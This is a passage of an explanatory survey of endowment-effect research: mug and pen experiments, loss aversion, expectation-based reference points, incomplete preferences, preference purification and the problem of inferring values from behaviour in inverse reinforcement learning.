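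Other studies have found a link. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, two members of Chapman's team, had reported one among students at Brown University. Chapman and colleagues saw hints of a positive relationship among people who scored in the top 5 to 10 percent on a short intelligence test, which might explain the Brown result. It would not explain the link that Simon Gächter and colleagues found in a German sample of non-students.

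One of the theories that fit the American data better is based on caution. Suppose a person is unsure whether a ticket is worth $3 or $5 to her. If she wants to avoid a bad deal, she won't sell for less than $5 or pay more than $3. She may or may not be as cautious about gambles that mix gains with losses, so the two tendencies can vary independently.

### Paying to keep a pen

An owner who names a selling price is both facing a loss and acting as a seller, so it is hard to separate loss aversion from bargaining habits as causes of the gap. Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020) separated the two in *The Endowment Effect* by asking some owners how much they would pay to keep what they had.

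The good was a university pen. Buyers saw the pen but did a dull task with a pencil, then said what they would pay for the pen. Owners were told the pen was theirs and used it for the task. Some owners then named a selling price, while others had to pay to keep it.

Someone who pays to keep a pen is avoiding a loss, but is spending money as a buyer would. She should pay more than a buyer if loss aversion causes the gap, but try to pay as little as a buyer does if habit causes it. The table gives the exact predictions of the loss-aversion model from the mug experiments, assuming that a pen is worth $3 as a gain and that losses count twice as much as gains.

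| Predicted price under loss aversion | If spending is not felt as a loss | If spending is felt as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to buy the pen | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Paying to keep the pen | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Selling the pen | $6.00 | $6.00 |

Under either view of spending, loss aversion predicts that people will pay twice as much to keep a pen as to buy one, so the experiment can test this without settling how buyers feel about spending. Smitizsky and colleagues found that people would pay about the same to keep the pen as to buy it, and that sellers asked for much more. They concluded that the results showed no evidence of loss aversion and that people were pricing strategically, as buyers or sellers.

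A defender of loss aversion could reply that an owner who must pay to keep her pen no longer feels that it is hers. She had used it as her own beforehand, but only briefly. A bigger problem for the habit explanation is that it applies only to prices, so it cannot explain exchange asymmetries like the one in the German panel.

### Expectations as the reference point

Loss aversion predicts little until someone specifies what counts as a loss. Economists usually assume that people compare outcomes with what they own. In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people instead compare outcomes with what they recently expected to have. On this theory, selling a mug feels like a loss to a student who expected to take it home, but a dealer feels no loss when she sells stock she expected to sell. This could explain why List's dealers traded so freely.

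It also makes the testable prediction that prices and swaps should change when researchers change what people expect to have but not what they own.

Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster tested this with mugs in 2011. *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung, 2022) describes the design. Everyone received a mug and named a selling price, which had only a 10 percent chance of being used. Whatever price they named, one group had an 80 percent chance of keeping the mug and a 10 percent chance of losing it, and the other group had the reverse. The prediction was that people who expected to keep their mugs would ask for more.

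They asked for $0.38 more on average, but the p-value was 0.44, so a difference at least this large would occur 44 percent of the time if expectations had no effect. The result became significant only after Ericson and Fuster used the logarithm of the prices and adjusted for how much each person valued a pen. A larger replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016 provides much better evidence for the theory. It found a difference of $0.95, with a p-value of 0.005.

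Rutledge and colleagues instead varied the price participants expected to receive for a mug. Participants had a 90 percent chance of having to sell the mug at a fixed price, which was 10 Australian cents for some and $6 for others. Those expecting $6 should feel worse about going home without the money, and so should accept less for the mug if they get to choose. They asked for between $0.79 and $2.06 less, depending on the analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant.

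Swapping experiments have been less favourable. Ericson and Fuster found that people were more likely to keep an item if they had expected little chance to exchange it. Heffetz and List found no significant effect in a much larger sample, and no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of the original effect.

In *Randomizing Endowments*, Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014) ran a more demanding test with 930 participants. They repeated the 1990 mug market but added a known chance that everyone would have to trade, whatever prices they had named. If that chance is 50 percent, an owner who plans to keep her mug and a buyer who plans not to buy one both expect to end up with a mug half the time. Because their expectations are identical, under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory the gap between their prices should vanish, and if the chance is higher, buyers should value the mug more than owners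 do.

The gap persisted at every probability tested, up to 99 percent. When the researchers explained the forced trades before showing anyone a mug, buyers' prices moved in the predicted direction, but only about half as far as predicted. Goette and colleagues suggested that people fail to foresee how a forced trade will make them feel. If so, expectations could still matter, but people would lack the perfect foresight that the theory assumes.

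### Do people differ in loss aversion?

Campos-Mercade, Goette, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the mixed results in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. They argue that earlier tests wrongly assumed that everyone is loss averse. Some people are gain-seeking, meaning they give gains more weight than losses, and the theory predicts that they will react to forced trades in the opposite way from loss-averse people.

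Suppose someone owns a thermos and faces a 50 percent chance of having to exchange it for a picnic mat. She may lose the thermos even if she tries to keep it, but if she agrees to swap, she knows she will get the mat and can adjust her expectations. The chance of a forced exchange should therefore make a loss-averse person more willing to swap. It should make a gain-seeking person less willing, because she enjoys the possible gain more than she dreads the possible loss.

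The researchers tested this on 607 people in 2015 and on another 417 in a pre-registered repeat in 2018. They gave each person one of two items and asked which one they liked and wanted more. They classed people who were unusually keen on the item they had received as more loss averse. Then they handed out one of two different items and offered a swap, with either no chance or a 50 percent chance of a forced exchange.

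When there was no chance of a forced exchange, 38 percent of people swapped. Adding that chance made no difference on average, but its effect varied with loss aversion in the predicted direction. The researchers estimate that it made someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains about 10 percentage points more likely to swap. Differences in taste for the first pair of items cannot easily explain this, because the second pair was different.

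The pattern of results fits the theory better than the numbers do. The theory predicts that someone who weighs gains and losses equally will not react at all, but by the same estimates she becomes about 12 percentage points less likely to swap. The model also explains only about 2 percent of the variation in who swapped. The estimated share of gain-seeking people depends heavily on statistical assumptions. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, put it at 38 percent, compared with 24 percent in the 2026 version.

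The German panel provides a simpler test of expectations. Fehr and Kübler told half of the respondents about the swap as soon as they received their gift, and the rest only at the end of the interview. Those who knew in advance had time to get used to the idea of going without the gift, so they should have swapped more often. The two groups swapped at almost exactly the same rate, and the sample was large enough to measure the difference precisely.

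Opposite reactions from loss-averse and gain-seeking people could cancel out here too, but Fehr and Kübler found little sign of such differences in their data. They suggested instead that people expect to keep an item from the moment they receive it, whatever they hear about swapping later. That would reconcile the result with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, but the theory would then predict much the same behaviour as the older view that people compare outcomes with what they own.

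## What the gap means for coherent preferences and for inferring values

Economists draw preferences as indifference curves, each joining the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally. If she has one stable ranking, her curves never cross. Knetsch's swapping experiment implies that most of his students had curves that crossed.

Suppose a student keeps a mug if she starts with a mug and keeps a chocolate bar if she starts with chocolate. If she owns the mug, she wants more than one bar in exchange, so her indifference curve through one mug passes above the point for one bar. If she owns the bar, she wants more than one mug in exchange, so her indifference curve through one bar passes above the point for one mug. Each curve is higher than the other at one end, so they must cross in between. She likes the mixture of mugs and chocolate at the crossing exactly as much as the mug or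 the bar. If she had a single ranking, she would therefore like the mug and the bar equally, but she strictly prefers whichever one she has.

Each of Knetsch's students chose only once. Of those given a mug, 89 percent went home with a mug, compared with 10 percent of those given chocolate. If the two groups had similar tastes, these results imply that at least 79 percent of students would have kept whichever good they received.

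### Can anyone exploit the gap?

A standard argument for coherent preferences is that other people can exploit incoherent ones. In a money pump, someone accepts a series of trades that leaves her with the goods she started with but less money.

The usual gap does not let a dealer profit by repeatedly buying a person's mug and selling it back. Suppose Ella will pay up to $2.25 for a mug and sell one for no less than $5.75, the median prices in the 1990 random-price experiment. A dealer who buys her mug and sells it back loses at least $3.50 each time. He could profit only if her buying price were above her selling price. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found this reversed pattern in several small language models, including one whose selling prices averaged $5.17 and buying prices $7.89 for mugs, notebooks and similar goods. If the models acted on those prices,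 a dealer could sell them goods, buy the goods back for less, and repeat.

The gap can still cost Ella money. If mugs trade at $4, she will keep a mug she already has but won't buy one, so whether she ends up with a mug depends on whether she started with one. Unless a mug is really worth exactly $4 to her, one of those choices is a mistake. She loses $1.75 by refusing to sell if it is worth $2.25 to her, or by failing to buy if it is worth $5.75.

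Some theories of loss aversion do permit money pumps. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden (2001) constructed an example that satisfies the assumptions of Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory, which combines loss aversion with the idea that a second loss adds less pain than the first. The table uses Munro and Sugden's numbers, with mugs and chocolate bars as the two goods.

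| Swap | Value of what she gains | Value of what she gives up | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mug and 3 bars for 2 mugs and 2 bars | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 2 mugs and 2 bars for 3 mugs and 1 bar | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 3 mugs and 1 bar for 1 mug and 3 bars | 17 | 14 | +3 |

She welcomes every swap and ends up where she began, so a dealer could charge her a small fee each time. The cycle works because she gains the mugs one at a time, valuing each gain at 12, but gives up both at once, for a loss of only 14. Giving up just one would have been a loss of 13.

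Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people trade in circles like this. They proposed a theory with the added condition that someone who has moved from one bundle of goods to another through a series of willing swaps will not strictly prefer to swap straight back. They argued that people in markets would learn to avoid exploitation, and that reluctance to give up what one has discourages every trade in a cycle.

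They also showed that this condition leaves room for an endowment effect. In one version of their model, a person has a stable long-run ranking, but what she currently owns makes her more reluctant to swap than that ranking implies. She accepts a swap only if it also leaves her no worse off in the long-run ranking, so she can never trade in a circle. Crossing indifference curves therefore rule out a single ranking that explains every choice, but they don't make a person exploitable.

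### Do preferences change with ownership?

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that preferences depend on the reference point. If they are right, Ella makes no mistake at $4, because a mug is worth more to her once she owns it.

Munro and Sugden pointed out that the change in preferences would have to be very fast, since Knetsch's students had owned their goods for only a few minutes. They suggested a kind of short-sightedness, in which a mug owner refuses chocolate that she would almost immediately come to prefer if she accepted the swap. They cited experiments in which George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found some evidence that people fail to predict such changes.

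In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), the economist Michael Mandler objected that behavioural economists treat one person with different possessions as several distinct agents. He argued that this makes many claims about preferences impossible to test and leaves no way to judge whether a decision makes the person better or worse off.

The complaint about testing is too strong if a theory specifies how preferences change. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of expectations made predictions precise enough to test, and some of them were wrong. Loss aversion has also done badly in several direct tests. In one, people would pay no more to keep a pen than to buy one. These results count against particular explanations of why ownership matters, but preferences might still change for another reason, such as attachment. The complaint about judging welfare is harder to answer. If Ella values the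 mug by one standard before she gets it and by another afterwards, her choices don't provide a third standard for comparing the two.

### Can people rank a mug and $4 at all?

Mandler proposed instead that preferences are stable but incomplete, meaning that a person cannot rank some pairs of options. Ella might be sure that a mug is better than $2.25 and that $5.75 is better than a mug, but be unable to rank a mug against the amounts in between. When she cannot rank two options, she keeps the one she has.

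Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If Ella were indifferent between a mug and $4, she would sell the mug for $4.50. If she cannot compare them, the extra 50 cents might not persuade her to sell.

Keeping what she has also protects her from losing money by trading back and forth. If she tossed a coin whenever she could not rank two options, she might sell her mug for $3, buy it back for $5, and be $2 poorer. This cannot happen if she trades only when she is sure the trade is an improvement. Mandler argued in *Economics without Preferences* that much of what looks like irrational attachment to the status quo is a sensible policy for people who lack a preference.

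Incomplete preferences fit several of the results. People can easily rank tokens with printed cash values, and tokens produced almost no gap. Clean air and safety are harder to compare with money and produced the largest gaps. Dealers know what their goods would fetch, which may be why they trade freely. Incomplete preferences also give no reason to expect a larger gap among people who dislike losing gambles, and the large American study found no such pattern.

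Incomplete preferences explain other results less well. Choosers, who had neither the mug nor the money, named prices between those of buyers and sellers. Incomplete preferences allow this but do not predict it, since choosers have no status quo to fall back on. They also do not readily explain why Americans' buying and selling prices for lottery tickets were almost uncorrelated, because differences in how much people like lotteries would have to cancel out differences in how unsure they are. Under Plott and Zeiler's full controls, people who owned a mug or a pen swapped freely, although they presumably found the two no easier to compare.

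Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested whether status quo bias depends on which options are ambiguous. They found the bias when only one option was ambiguous, but not when both or neither were. Neither loss aversion nor the incomplete-preferences model they considered predicts this pattern. It suggests that people keep the status quo when two options differ in kind, which is close to Mandler's idea. But difficulty of comparison alone cannot be the cause, because two ambiguous options should also be hard to compare.

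The price gap alone does not show whether preferences are incomplete or change with ownership, because either can produce a buying price of $2.25 and a selling price of $5.75. If owning the mug changed Ella's preferences, she refuses to sell it for $4 because she now prefers it to the money, but if her preferences are incomplete, her refusal does not reveal a preference for either.

### Does the procedure hide stable preferences?

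On Plott and Zeiler's reading, Ella may have one stable value for the mug that the experiment prevents her from expressing. This reading explains why careful training sometimes closed the gap and why changes in wording and placement removed the exchange asymmetry. It explains the 2015 experiments less well, because the gap persisted among people who understood the pricing task.

Even if the reading is correct, it only partly defends the standard view. If the wording of a question and the position of a mug can eliminate the gap, people's choices still depend on more than the goods they take home. An observer who sees Ella keep her mug can't tell whether she likes it, thinks it rude to return a gift, or doesn't want to get up.

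An economist can restore a stable ranking by describing the outcomes in more detail. Ella might prefer "chocolate" to "a mug", but prefer "a mug" to "chocolate after handing back a present". Her choices are then consistent. But almost any choices become consistent if the descriptions are detailed enough, and the economist has to know what Ella cares about before deciding which details to include.

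### Which price counts?

It is hard to infer what people value from their choices when those choices imply two different values for the same good. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrated the problem with Experiment 6, where sellers valued a mug at $7.12 and choosers at $3.12. Being told that a mug is already yours is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, so the difference looks irrational, but that does not establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

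Infante and colleagues contrasted the mug case with that of people who buy electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff. The electricity is the same on either tariff, so an observer can safely call the more expensive choice a mistake, but has no comparable way to determine the correct price of a mug.

Policy decisions can depend on whether a public good is valued by what people would pay for it or by what they would accept to give it up. Suppose that 10,000 residents would each pay $10 to protect a wetland but would demand $100 to give it up, a ratio typical of surveys of public goods, and that a developer would gain $500,000 by draining it. The development should go ahead if the wetland is valued at the $100,000 residents would pay, but not if it is valued at the $1 million they would demand. Mandler noted that economists have tended to use the smallest valuations people report, which biases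 their advice against public goods.

*Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes treating one option as better than another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If we ignore the small income effect, Ella chooses a mug over $2 and $6 over a mug whether or not she starts with a mug, so the method ranks the mug above $2 and below $6. At $4 her choice depends on whether she already owns the mug, so the method gives no ranking.

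Bernheim and Rangel's method never overrules what people consistently choose, and under weak assumptions its rankings contain no cycles. But it helps least where the gap is largest. In the wetland example, it gives no answer for any development worth between $100,000 and $1 million. On Mandler's reading, people have no preference in that range, but the method does not depend on that reading. Ella, for example, might have a firm preference at $4 that her conflicting choices do not reveal.

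To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel suggested discarding choices people make when something impairs their attention or ability to process information. For example, an economist could ignore the prices of mug owners who misunderstood the random-price procedure. This works for confusion about the rules, which researchers can test for, but it does not settle whether an owner who understands the rules and hates to part with her mug is also making a mistake.

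### The rational self beneath the errors

Many behavioural economists have gone further and tried to reconstruct what a person would choose if she reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein relied on a version of it in *Nudge*, which proposes steering people towards choices that would make them better off by their own judgement.

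One such method, which Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for medical decisions, estimates how loss averse a patient is and removes its effect from her stated preferences. An equivalent correction for Experiment 6 would divide the sellers' $7.12 by the estimated loss aversion of 2.28 to get the choosers' $3.12. This correction assumes that loss aversion is an error and that the choosers were right.

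Infante and colleagues objected that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Removing the shell is supposed to reveal the agent's coherent preferences. But nobody has explained how this inner agent forms preferences, or why they should be coherent.

In one thought experiment, SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. The display might also influence SuperReasoner, because he could know everything about the cake's ingredients and still be unable to work out how much to want it. Likewise, a mug owner who reasoned better might understand the rules of the experiment and know the price at the campus bookstore, but be just as unhappy to give up the mug.

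This objection is serious for *Nudge*, which describes people's welfare "as judged by themselves". If people's own judgements change with ownership even when they reason perfectly, a policymaker has no single judgement to respect. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasons. On that account, purified preferences need not belong to a hidden inner agent. For the mug, however, coherence requires only that Ella have one price, and does not favour $2.25 over $5.75.

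### Separating values from biases

AI researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal those preferences.

Mindermann and Armstrong described a person as having two parts, a reward function R, which records how much she values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). An observer sees the behaviour but neither part, and for every R there is some p that produces exactly what the observer sees. To prove this, they needed only a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed behaviour directly. More observation would not help, because they assumed the observer already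 knows what the person would do in every situation.

For example, each row below predicts that Ella will pay up to $2.25 for a mug and sell one for no less than $5.75.

| What Ella values | How she turns it into prices |
|---|---|
| A mug is always worth $2.25 | She overprices what she owns by $3.50 |
| A mug is always worth $5.75 | She bids $3.50 too little when she buys |
| A mug is always worth $4.00 | She bargains from habit, by $1.75 each way |
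| A mug is worth $2.25 before she owns it and $5.75 afterwards | She makes no error |
| She wants the worst possible deal | She always does the opposite of what would get it |

Mindermann and Armstrong argued that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, a person values nothing and just follows a fixed set of behaviours, and in another, she values doing exactly what she does, which makes every action perfect. Reversing both her values and her planner, as in the last row of the table, also produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

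They then conjectured that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. One reply is that a detailed account of Ella's values and biases may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, in which case the useless explanations would be no simpler. Their argument would also seem to show that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, since a "law" could list everything that happens.

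The reply weakens the conjecture but does not remove the problem of reversed values, because the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the original. An observer can dismiss the reversed explanation by assuming that people usually act in line with what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption. It is reasonable, but it does not come from the behaviour itself. They inferred that people share many such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

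For the mug, assuming that people are roughly rational rules out the last row of the table and leaves the other four. The observer could ask Ella which of those four is right, but her answer may depend on how the question is asked. Mindermann and Armstrong cited evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values.
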